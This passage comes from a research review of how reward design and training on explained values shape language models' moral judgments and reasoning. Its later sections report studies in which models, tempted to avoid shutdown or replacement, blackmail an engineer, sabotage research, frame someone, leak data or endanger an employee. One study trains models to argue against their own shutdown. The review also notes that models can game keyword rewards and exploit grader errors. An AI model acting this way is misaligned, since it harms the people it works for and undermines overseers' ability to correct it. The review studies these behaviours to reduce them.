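The difference is smaller than the 18% suggests. When the prompt contained no example texts, the reasoning models missed the true share on these divided texts by about 25 points on average. The conventional chatbots missed it by 21 points when they reasoned first and by 26 when they didn't. So the reasoning models did about as well as chatbots that answered immediately, without the improvement that chatbots got from reasoning first. All of them did worse than a program that always answered "50%", which would have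 missed by no more than 17 points because the true shares lay between one third and two thirds. The models had no information indicating that these texts were all divided, but their errors show how readily they predict agreement.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two of the largest models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labeling instructions, as if every rater would apply them the same way, while the conventional model considered how people from different backgrounds might react. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer encourages a model to look for one in this task too.

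That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the two families of models differ in many ways besides that one reward. Four of the five reasoning models also never trained with the correctness reward. DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning on its largest model's outputs, so they may have picked up that model's style of reasoning without the effects of the reward. The correctness rewards also concerned mathematics and code, not hate speech.

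### From known answers to contested ones

The evidence of overconfidence is good for questions with known answers. Models are overconfident in trivia, mathematics and moderation, whether researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number or read the probability of the answer word. The three experiments that measured overconfidence during or after training all used Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models most people use.

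The case for overconfidence on contested questions still rests mostly on inference. The mathematics suggests it, and the closest experiments are Bereket and Leskovec's on chance outcomes and Gao, Shi and colleagues' on opinion surveys. Neither study trained a model on moral questions with a plain verdict-only reward and then compared its confidence with how much people agree.

The effect might be weaker on such questions, because chatbots have usually had a good deal of training to give balanced answers to moral questions before verdict rewards are introduced, and a short run might not undo it. A model could also learn to give a firm verdict when the format demands one and still describe the disagreement accurately when asked about it. Ni and colleagues report results that give some reason to doubt that, but they didn't test the same model before and after training.

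The missing experiment could use existing methods. It would need a few hundred moral questions with about 100 votes each, and four copies of one model. Researchers would train the first copy with a verdict-only reward for matching the majority label, and the second with the same reward for matching a randomly chosen vote. The third would learn from the same random votes by supervised fine-tuning, with the same opportunity to reason before answering, and the fourth would train with the Brier-score reward. Researchers would then ask each copy every question many times and check how closely its share of yes answers, its stated confidence and its estimate of how people would vote match the actual votes. If the mathematics holds in practice, the first two copies should say yes nearly every time on a question where 70% of people voted yes. It is harder to predict whether they would still estimate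 the split correctly.

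## Training experiments on reasoning

A model can match the answer key, state a sensible confidence and still give bad reasons for its verdict. Reasons are harder to test than confidence because somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason. Most researchers have either compared a model's reasons with human ones or graded them against criteria that experts wrote.

### Right verdicts with flawed reasons

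Wang and colleagues measured how often judge models reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The judges read two responses to a request, criticized both and chose the better one. In one example, the responses explained the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both accurate and chose the first for its structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A reward based only on the verdict would give the judge full credit even though it missed those errors.

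When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, models almost never reached a right answer through an invalid solution. The judges may not have been guessing, even though the small judge's 44% is close to the 43% in the earlier example of lucky guesses. A model can choose a response for a good reason and then write down a poor one.

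Here, "flawed" means that the judge's critique overlapped too little with one a person had written about the same responses. Another model extracted the main points from both critiques and scored the overlap, so a judge that noticed a real fault the person hadn't mentioned could count as flawed. The method agreed with Wang and colleagues' own labels on 45 of 49 critiques, but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. For mathematics, they instead compared each solution with a reference solution. The contrast between the tasks is probably real, since a judge with a bad reason still picks the better of two responses about half the time, but its exact size means little.

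Wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that a wrong verdict indicates bad reasoning. Their measure makes this result hard to avoid, because a judge that prefers the other response will make different points from the human critic. On the doctor question, a thoughtful case for "no" would share very little with a rater's reasons for "yes", so it would count as flawed.

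Wang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if its critique overlapped enough with a human one. Because human critiques are scarce, they trained a second model to predict the bonus for examples that had no human critique. An otherwise identical judge trained only on verdicts did worse on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports an average score of 61.6% for the verdict-only judge and 64.8% for the judge also trained on critiques, but the latter's seven scores in the paper's table average 63.4%, so the gain was about two points.

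The critiques changed more than the verdicts did. The verdict-trained judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, while the other judge used 4,436. It relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while the other judge more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The smaller vocabulary suggests that the verdict reward led the judge to write formulaic critiques, though a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee that a critique is sound.

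Instead of collecting human critiques, a developer could try asking a model whether the reasons are sound. When asked directly about the same 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments matched the researchers' labels 73% of the time, GPT-5-mini's 49% and GPT-4o-mini's 27%. Newer models may do better, but a reward based on graders like these would often have reinforced bad critiques.

### Reasons that don't affect the answer

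Reasoning can also be sensible without influencing the verdict. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer, and tested the reasoning in two ways.

To test whether a model used its reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off at each point, made the model answer immediately, and measured how likely it was to give the answer it had reached with the full reasoning. If cutting the reasoning short does not change this likelihood, the model had in effect settled on the answer before it started reasoning. To test whether the reasoning was complete, the researchers removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If that model reached the same answer both times, the reasoning was clear enough to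 understand without the question.

In the main experiment, training a 3-billion-parameter model improved its accuracy, but the influence of the reasoning on the answer decreased on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the completeness of the reasoning decreased on 17. By the end of training, cutting the reasoning short made little difference on 18 tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. On the tasks where influence and completeness both ended up very low, this version was about as accurate or more accurate, which is good evidence that the written reasoning did not help the model answer those tasks.

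On tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures reliably improved instead of declining. In geometry, for example, the model learned to write out the equations it needed. So rewarding the answer can teach real reasoning when a model needs it to do well. The first measure also has a weakness, because a model that solves a puzzle early and spends the rest of its reasoning checking the result gets a low score.

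A little supervised fine-tuning on good examples of reasoning before the reinforcement learning fixed most of the problem. So did adding a reward for the two measures, which gave about the same accuracy as rewarding the answer alone.

Yu and colleagues mostly avoided yes-or-no tasks, so their results don't directly cover verdict training on moral questions. The problem could easily be worse for those questions. Pretraining exposes a model to many arguments about assisted dying, so it may be set to answer "yes" before it writes any reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues' experiment with swapped reasoning doesn't rule this out, because it showed only that the verdict follows the stated conclusion, not that the argument produced that conclusion.

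### Three moral theories and a list of keywords

An and Du's MoralReason experiments come closer to contested questions, and part of the reward was for reasoning. The utilitarian score rose on unseen dilemmas, and An and Du conclude from this that a model can learn a moral theory and apply it to new situations.

The reward for reasoning counted keywords from a list for the target theory, without checking whether they formed an argument. Each keyword earned 0.3 points, up to a limit of 2, so seven were enough for the maximum. An and Du chose the limit so that keywords couldn't make up for a wrong choice. But once all four answers in a GRPO group make the same choice, their rewards differ only by keywords, and training favors whichever answer uses the most.

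All three runs used the combined reward, so the experiment doesn't compare it with rewarding only the decision. All three also began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the three theories. An improvement on new dilemmas therefore can't show whether rewarding reasoning helped or whether the decision reward would have been enough. Anthropic's experiments on explained and unexplained choices come closer to that comparison.

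The answer key also offers a shortcut. An and Du trained and tested only on the 171 dilemmas where the three theories disagree, using 119 for training and 50 for testing. Over all 680 dilemmas, the utilitarian key favors the first of the two actions 59% of the time, which looks fairly balanced. It is much less balanced on the 171, as the published counts show:

- On the other 509 dilemmas, all three theories pick the same action.
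- The duty-based key picks the second action on only about 171 dilemmas in total, so the theories can agree on the second action at most 171 times. They must therefore agree on the first at least 338 times.
- The utilitarian key picks the first action 398 times, so at most 60 of those can fall among the 171 disputed dilemmas.

The utilitarian key therefore picks the second action on nearly two-thirds of the disputed dilemmas at minimum. The correlations An and Du report between the keys imply that the share is roughly 80% or more. A model that always chose the second action would look strongly utilitarian, unless the 50 test dilemmas differ greatly from the rest.

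Shuffling the options would stop a model from using their position, but the model could still learn to favor the more drastic act. In the paper's examples, the first action is to hold back, and the second is to kill a wounded soldier, shoot an armed abuser or help a mother die. A preference for drastic acts would carry over to new dilemmas of the same kind, but it is much cruder than working out which act does the most good.

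The same correlations may help explain why training on virtue ethics brought no improvement. The virtue key differs from both of the other keys on only about 17 of the 171 dilemmas, so little in the training data was specific to virtue ethics. An and Du attribute the result to the starting model's existing lean toward virtue ethics, which could also be true.

Rescaling magnifies the differences between the theories, so the best utilitarian score, 0.964, means that the model's choices fitted the utilitarian key much better than the other two. The score is not the share of dilemmas on which the model chose the utilitarian action.

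### Grading an argument apart from its verdict

A better reward for reasoning needs a way to grade it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer. Only 39% graded the quality of the reasoning, and none checked whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis for its verdict. Yu and colleagues' method of cutting the reasoning short is one way to start checking this.

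Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about most moral questions above a certain level of complexity, so a test shouldn't require one answer. They would instead look for the qualities people expect of one another in a society with many moral views. A reasonable adviser reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. On the doctor question, either verdict could pass this test.

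Their review also finds that nearly all the tests present cases in which somebody has already picked out the morally relevant facts. The question about the nurse does this too, since it leaves out the hundreds of other things a nurse would notice on a shift. Training on such questions would give a model no practice at noticing that a situation raises a moral question, even if the reward graded reasoning perfectly.

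Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, show how to grade reasoning on a large scale without requiring a particular verdict. They recruited 53 experts, most with doctorates, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. A second expert reviewed each dilemma's criteria. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. The largest group, 39%, concerns whether the answer identifies the relevant considerations, and another 24% concerns how it weighs them. The rest cover clarity, practical help and avoiding harm.

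A rubric for the doctor question might give 3 points for considering pressure from relatives, 2 for asking whether the patient could change their mind, and 2 for discussing other ways to relieve pain. It might take away 3 for inventing a medical fact, such as the claim about nurses who always get caught. An answer that meets the first two criteria and invents nothing earns 5 of the 7 available points, whether it ends in "yes" or "no".

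To test whether the rubrics were neutral, Chiu and colleagues had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets' scores averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rubrics also separated good arguments from mediocre and poor ones. However, 30 dilemmas are too few to rule out a bias on particular subjects. About 8% of the criteria penalize illegal or harmful advice. Where assisted dying is a crime, an answer that supports it could lose points on these criteria however well argued it is.

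The experts' backgrounds may also affect what counts as good reasoning. About 83% were from the United States, Britain or Canada, and 74% were men. A philosopher, for example, may value explicit weighing of principles more than a nurse would, and a rubric with many criteria that reward this would favor answers that sound like philosophy.

*MoReBench* uses another model, the open GPT-oss-120b, to apply the criteria. The researchers chose it mainly for its price. Its F1 score against human experts was at least 0.76 in every group of answers they checked, so it made a fair number of mistakes on individual criteria. Many of these should cancel out when the score combines 20 or more criteria, unless the grader tends to make the same kind of mistake. Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, so *MoReBench* includes a second score that corrects for length.

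Chiu and colleagues found that models' scores on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their moral reasoning scores. This is some evidence against the hope that training a model to reason with correctness rewards will also teach it to reason well about values. But they compared finished models that differ in many ways, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one reward.

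### Training on the rubric

Zhang and colleagues turned these rubrics into a training reward. A small model judged, yes or no, whether the answer met each criterion. The reward was the weighted share of desirable criteria that the answer met, minus the weighted share of undesirable ones it met. The reward still came from yes-or-no checks, but there were at least 20 of them, and they concerned the reasoning more than the verdict.

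They compared several training methods. GRPO, DAPO (a later, similar method) and others train the model toward the answers with the highest reward. FlowRL is instead designed to preserve many good answers by making each answer's probability proportional to a measure of its reward. The scores below are for single answers to the main set of dilemmas.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
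| None | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Every method improved both models. DAPO did best, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on values doesn't need methods that seek diverse answers. The table supports a weaker claim, since FlowRL, which does seek diverse answers, beat GRPO on both models and lost only to the better reward-maximizing methods. The test also gave no credit for diversity, because it scored each answer separately. Eight good answers based on different moral outlooks would earn the same average as eight near copies of one good answer.

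The test scored the same kind of criteria that the training rewarded, so the models may have become better at meeting the rubric rather than at moral reasoning. The reward also came from a small grader trained on GPT-5's decisions, which agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the main dilemmas and 69% on those that ask for a particular moral theory. GPT-5 itself made mistakes when Chiu and colleagues compared it with human experts. Qwen2.5-7B improved most on the theory dilemmas, from 0.45 to 0.76, and the small grader was least reliable on those. If that grader also scored the final results, part of the improvement may come from exploiting its errors.

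Zhang and colleagues show what the models had learned by printing six answers to one dilemma, two from each of three training methods. In the dilemma, a brand gives a fashion blogger a dress and offers career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is of poor quality. All six answers describe the situation, list the advantages and disadvantages of each option, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

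This is good advice, and most people would probably agree with it. The answers may be alike because the models had found what a sensible person would say, or because the rubric rewards a thorough list followed by a compromise. In the second case, the models would write much the same thing about a dilemma that allows no compromise, such as the doctor question, where the doctor either helps the patient to die or doesn't. In a stronger test, experts who had never seen the rubric would compare answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

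The rubric reward at least avoids one fault of the verdict reward, since it would almost certainly rank the careful answer about the nurse above the line of padding.

### Rewarding the better argument

A developer could also drop the answer key and the rubric and reward whichever argument is better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind with a small model, Gemma-4 4B. They hoped that a model that argued well would also judge well.

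They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both competing duties. This kept the model from earning a reward with an easy compromise like the fashion blogger's. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned moral theory. The same model then compared every pair in both orders and picked the better one each time. If its pick changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. An argument earned more reward for doing better in these comparisons and lost some for being longer than the others in its group.

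The model was a reasonable judge of arguments at the start. On pairs of arguments that people had rated, it chose the one people preferred 93% of the time when their preference was strong, and 55% when it was weak. These figures exclude the third of pairs on which the model had no consistent preference.

After training, the researchers tested the model on material it had not seen:

| Test | Before | After |
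|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the way the user frames the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row shows a real improvement in how consistently the model answers when the options change places. This test used the same 680 ambiguous dilemmas as An and Du, and the model still recognized their difficulty, describing them as ambiguous slightly more often than before. The third row is more worrying. In that test, the model reads about a conflict from one person's side and then from the other's. It agreed with whoever was speaking in nearly half the cases, and training barely changed this.

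Accuracy on fables fell by about three points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of fables. It is less clear that the drop shows worse moral judgment, because choosing the moral of a fable is partly reading comprehension and each fable has only one reference answer. But if better arguments led to better judgment, accuracy should have risen.

The training changed the model's style most. The model used "must" and "should" much more and "because" less, and it wrote shorter sentences. The same changes appeared under all five moral theories. The reward favored words like "must" more than any other feature the researchers measured, so the model seems to have learned a confident tone as part of arguing well. A judge that agrees with people about finished arguments can still be a poor target for training, because training increases whatever features the judge favors.

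De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for firm conclusions learns to reach one quickly, and that the easiest premises to use are those the user supplied. This would explain why decisiveness and acceptance of the user's framing rose together. They didn't test the idea during training, but an experiment without training fits it. When they put four chosen examples of the desired behavior in the original model's prompt, its reversals fell to 2.1%, lower than training had achieved. It sided with the narrator only 26.8% of the time and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

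Even four random examples reduced reversals to 4.3%, so a low reversal rate is fairly easy to produce and is weak evidence of good judgment. Passing the reversed pairs described earlier is weak evidence for the same reason.

Two further training runs, one with dilemmas that a model had invented and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, gave the same broad pattern. Each version was trained only once, on one small model, which always acted as its own judge. A different judge might have rewarded a less insistent style. No version was trained on verdicts, so the experiment can't show that rewarding arguments is worse than rewarding a yes or no. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared rewards on actions with rewards on reasoning in agents under pressure. Both made the largest model similarly robust, while a random reward produced no robustness.

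### Whether moral training generalizes

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) doubt that current training teaches moral reasoning at all. (This is not the Liu group that worked on content moderation at Meta.) Language models learn which words appear in similar contexts, but two situations can raise the same moral issue and share almost no words. In one dataset, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both belong to a category about respect for authority. A model that relies on similar wording will struggle to connect them.

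To test this, they trained BERT, a small model also used in the ETHICS experiments, to sort situations by moral category. For comparison, they also trained it to sort sentences as positive or negative. They increased the training set from 1,000 examples to as many as 210,000. Accuracy on new sentences kept rising and came close to 100%. Accuracy on new moral situations did not improve in one dataset, the main source of Delphi's training data, and improved only slightly in the other.

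The result suggests that more examples of the same kind may not fix moral training. But it could also come from disagreement among the people who labeled the situations. If two people often put the same situation in different categories, no amount of data can bring a model close to 100% accuracy. People usually agree more easily on whether a sentence is positive or negative.

Liu and colleagues also trained two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, to write a short moral judgment of a situation. When Mistral first named the moral category, the word overlap between its judgments and the reference judgments rose from 0.23 to 0.46 in one dataset and from 0.07 to 0.31 in the other. Having it write a general rule first helped just as much in the first dataset but slightly lowered the score in the second. Intermediate steps can therefore help a model reach the expected verdict, although word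 overlap doesn't measure whether its reasoning is sound.

To find out where the improvement came from, they then took a sample of training situations for each new situation and ranked them mainly by how similar the model's internal representation of each was to its representation of the new one. In at least 97% of tests, the model rated the judgments from the more similar half as more likely to apply to the new situation. The researchers conclude that the models extend verdicts to cases that resemble the training set, without learning the principle behind the verdicts.

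That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a person with sound principles would also judge similar cases alike. The researchers checked how many of the ten most helpful training situations belonged to the same moral category as the new one, and naming the category during training mostly didn't increase that share. But in the comparison task, which the models handled well, only about half of the most helpful sentences had the same label as the new sentence, roughly what chance would give with two labels. The check therefore doesn't reliably detect whether a model has learned the relevant distinction.

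The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning and situations with a single moral issue. Liu and colleagues say their conclusion doesn't depend on the training objective, but they didn't test reinforcement learning. Delphi learned partly from the same data, yet its verdicts on killing a bear changed sensibly with the circumstances, so this kind of training can teach a model more than word matching.

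Their doubt is still a good reason to make tests harder. An and Du's unseen dilemmas came from the same collection as their training dilemmas and probably shared many of its patterns. A model trained on the doctor question could instead be tested on a climber whose injured partner begs him to cut the rope. This case shares almost no vocabulary with medicine, but like the doctor question, it depends on consent and on the difference between letting someone die and causing their death. If the model raises those considerations unprompted, and changes its verdict when the partner hasn't asked him to cut the rope, it has probably learned something about why the training answers were right.

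## Training on reasons compared with training on correct choices

A model that handles the climber's case well has learned something about why its training answers were right. A developer can hope that the model learns those reasons from the verdicts alone, or can include them in the training data.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic come closest to comparing the two approaches. They used three tests that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model is handling a company's email when it learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in an average of 22% of runs across the three tests.

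### The same choice with more ethical reasoning

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of invented situations much like the tests, keeping only those in which the model resisted the temptation. The rate of harmful actions fell only to 15%.

The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. In the best version, they told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses. The choice in these responses was the same as before, but they more often discussed its ethics. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

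A third training set matched that result with only 3 million tokens, though it didn't resemble the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much of the network an automatic defense should be allowed to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, set after an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but recent attacks have moved faster than staff can approve a defense. The model declines to pick a number. It asks what caused the earlier blackout, suggests different limits for reversible and irreversible measures, and says the decision belongs to the people who run the grid. If the user had asked whether to raise the limit, a reward based only on the yes-or-no verdict would have scored this answer 0.

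The model trained on advice also behaved better than the others on a broader assessment of misconduct. The 85-million-token set contained ethical reasoning too, so this comparison is better evidence about the choice of situations than about the effect of reasons. It does show that what a model learns from advising a person can carry over to its own actions under temptation.

### What changed along with the reasons

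The transcripts in the first set also contained some reasons. In a sample that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity." The experiment therefore compares some ethical reasoning with more and better ethical reasoning.

The conduct shown in the samples may have changed as well. In the matching sample from the improved set, the model plans to document an unfair decision and object through proper channels. A filter that checks only whether the model gave in to temptation treats this plan the same as a bare refusal, but the plan gives the model something else to do. Some of the drop from 15% to 3% could come from learning these alternatives.

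Claude drafted each response in the advice set under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, then reread the draft beside the relevant section and rewrote it. Training on the unrewritten drafts left the rate of harmful actions at 19%, close to the 22% before any training. Keeping the rewriting but leaving out a separate step that improved the users' questions gave a rate of 2%, which was within the margin of error of the result from the full process. The drafts presumably gave some reasons already, since they were advice about ethical dilemmas, so including reasons was not enough. But rewriting can improve many things at once, such as tone, practical suggestions and fit with the constitution, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

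Most of the runs used supervised fine-tuning, which is faster to experiment with. The researchers say they have used the same situations in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they give no figures. Reinforcement learning can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that training on scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved behavior outside the training domains. Still, a developer who wanted reinforcement learning to favor well-explained refusals would have to reward the reasoning as well as the verdict.

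The tests also concern an AI's own conduct, and hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail an engineer. The reasons helped the model apply a verdict that people already agree on to a new situation. People disagree about whether a doctor may help a patient to die, so the developer would first have to decide whose reasons to teach.

### Two value systems with the same verdicts

Reasons could help because a set of correct choices usually fits more than one rule. Suppose a developer trains a model on the first three questions below:

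| Question | If the patient's wishes decide | If the patient's health decides |
|---|---|---|
| May a surgeon remove an inflamed appendix from a patient who agrees? | Yes | Yes |
| May a dentist fill a decayed tooth for a patient who asks? | Yes | Yes |
| May a doctor give a harmful drug to a patient who refuses it? | No | No |
| New case: may a doctor give a lifesaving transfusion to an adult who refuses it? | No | Yes |

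A model that follows either rule gets the full reward on all three training questions. A thousand more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two rules, and the model's answer about the transfusion would depend on which rule was already easier for it to apply. Attaching a reason to the first answer, such as "yes, because she agreed" or "yes, because it will make her well," could show which rule is intended. Adding the transfusion case to the training set could also do this, but the developer would first have to notice that the two rules give different answers there.

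In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) test a way of supplying the reasons in advance. After a model has learned to predict text, but before training it on example conversations, they train it on a large collection of generated documents that discuss its intended values and the reasons for them.

In one demonstration, two copies of a small Llama model trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first trained on documents that attributed such preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

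The effect is less dependable than the example suggests. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on six models with both sets of documents, making twelve comparisons. Each tested whether the documents and the cheese conversations had more effect together than separately. The result was a clear yes in six comparisons, a marginal yes in one, and no clear effect in five. Some of the change came from the documents alone, since a model trained on many documents in favor of affordability may come to favor it without the cheese conversations.

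### Explanations and misconduct

Li and colleagues also tried their method on misconduct tests similar to Anthropic's, in which a model could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The documents explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
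|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The conversations in the middle row already included reasoning, so the documents had an additional effect. Baines and colleagues got similar figures both when they tested the published models and when they retrained Qwen2.5-32B. The documents' advantage may be largest when examples are scarce. Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero when trained only on conversations with reasoning, using up to 80,000 of them.

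Another of these experiments isolates the effect of explanations better than Anthropic's does. Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one instead added more detailed rules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time after training with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

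### When the examples conflict or disappear

Baines and colleagues built a tougher test, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages for a fictional shipping office. The model can follow a "Charter," which requires suitable skills and then gives priority to crews that have had less work, or it can choose the cheapest crew. In 8,192 training examples, both rules picked the same crew, so the examples fitted either motive, as did the three medical questions above.

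The documents determined which rule the model learned. After training on documents about the Charter, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, followed the Charter in 90% of new cases where the rules disagreed. After training on documents about profit, it chose the cheapest crew in 92% of those cases. A control model trained on unrelated text followed the Charter in 37%.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the rules led to different crews and the answer was the cheapest one. After this change, the model that had read about the Charter followed it in only 13% of new cases. In the opposite experiment, 164 examples favoring the Charter reduced the profit model's choice of the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. It chose the Charter's crew in only 38% of cases, so the reversal was partial.

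The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples gave no information about which rule was right. Every example that distinguished the rules contradicted the documents. But a developer with a large answer key for contested questions could easily have a few labels that contradict its own documents. If raters' tendency to agree produced the wrong label on a few close questions, and two value systems differed only on those questions, the labels could outweigh a long explanation of the intended values.

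The model that had seen the contrary examples could still recite the Charter, and it endorsed following rules over making money about as often as before. Asking it about its values would not have revealed that its choices had changed.

About half of the documents contained worked examples of a clerk applying a rule. Reading the original documents raised the rate at which a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the Charter from 22% to 65%. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with general descriptions, the rate rose only to 37%. So about two-thirds of the benefit depended on the worked examples.

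A related experiment left two of the Charter's seven rules out of the later training examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time if it had trained on documents about them and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Removing worked examples of the two rules from the documents reduced the benefit in both models. Both models followed the other five rules almost perfectly, with or without the documents.

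These experiments provide less evidence about moral reasons than about descriptions, because the documents mostly explain how a clerk applies the Charter and present exact compliance as the clerk's purpose. Some mention fairness or the need for decisions that an auditor can check, but few argue that the Charter is a good set of rules. Training on a better justification might have generalized further. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

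One experiment comes close to verdict-only reward. The researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the cases where both rules picked the same crew. When a newer Gemma model answered without reasoning first, the version that had read about the Charter followed it only 8 points more often than the control, a much smaller gain than under supervised fine-tuning. All versions of the model ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. When the model reasoned first, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. In either case, the model had no incentive to act on the Charter, because following either rule earned the same reward in training.

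### Small experiments on stating a reason

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, reduce the question to a simple habit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 150 mathematics problems in which the solution ended with the answer in a box. They wanted it to box its answers to everything, including requests for gift ideas.

| Sentence before each training solution | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
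|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |

The second row is weaker evidence for training on reasons than it looks, because the sentence gives no reason for boxing answers. It states the rule, and the word "always" makes clear that the rule isn't limited to mathematics. The solutions alone fitted both "box answers to mathematics problems" and "box every answer," so the sentence, like the explanations about cheese, showed which rule was meant. Writing the sentence also had an effect in itself, since the researchers could make a model box more answers by starting its response with it.

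The third and fourth rows are harder to explain because neither sentence mentions boxes, yet both greatly increased boxing. The phrase "set of problems" may have made other requests seem more like mathematics, but the researchers don't know the cause. Without these controls, the whole rise from 10.3% to 94.5% would have looked like an effect of the stated rule.

Another experiment tested a moral habit, giving weight to animal suffering. One training response says that moving a harmless spider outdoors is kinder than killing it because spiders may have experiences that matter. A "stripped" version gives the same advice, but its reasons are that moving the spider avoids a mess and that spiders eat pests. Models trained on the responses about suffering showed more concern for animals on new questions than models trained on the stripped ones.

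That is partly because the measure scored how much concern for animals a response expressed. A model that had learned to mention suffering would score higher even if it gave the same advice. A test of whether reasons improve choices would have to score the advice separately.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to argue for their own continued operation. The version with the most explicit personal motives resisted shutdown most strongly in new conversations, which shows that explicit reasons can strengthen bad habits as well as good ones. The stripped responses still argued against shutdown, for example because it would interrupt unfinished work, so the experiment compares two kinds of reason.

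Training a model on reasons written by another model can lower its accuracy on unrelated questions. After training on Claude's philosophical responses, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the difficult science questions in GPQA fell from about 70% to 48%. Mixing in about 3,000 of Qwen's own responses to unrelated requests brought accuracy back to 69%, and harmful actions remained rare.

### Whether reasons can replace examples

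None of these experiments is a good reason for a developer to drop examples. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor example conversations alone worked nearly as well as the two together. A preliminary experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is consistent with this. It trained a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, including their reasons for not behaving badly, and then on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The documents affected the model's answers to questions about similar stories, but in realistic tasks it behaved no better on average than a model that hadn't been trained on them. The documents may have had so little lasting effect because the model received no example conversations showing the desired behavior, though stories about AIs also differ from an explanation of a model's own values.

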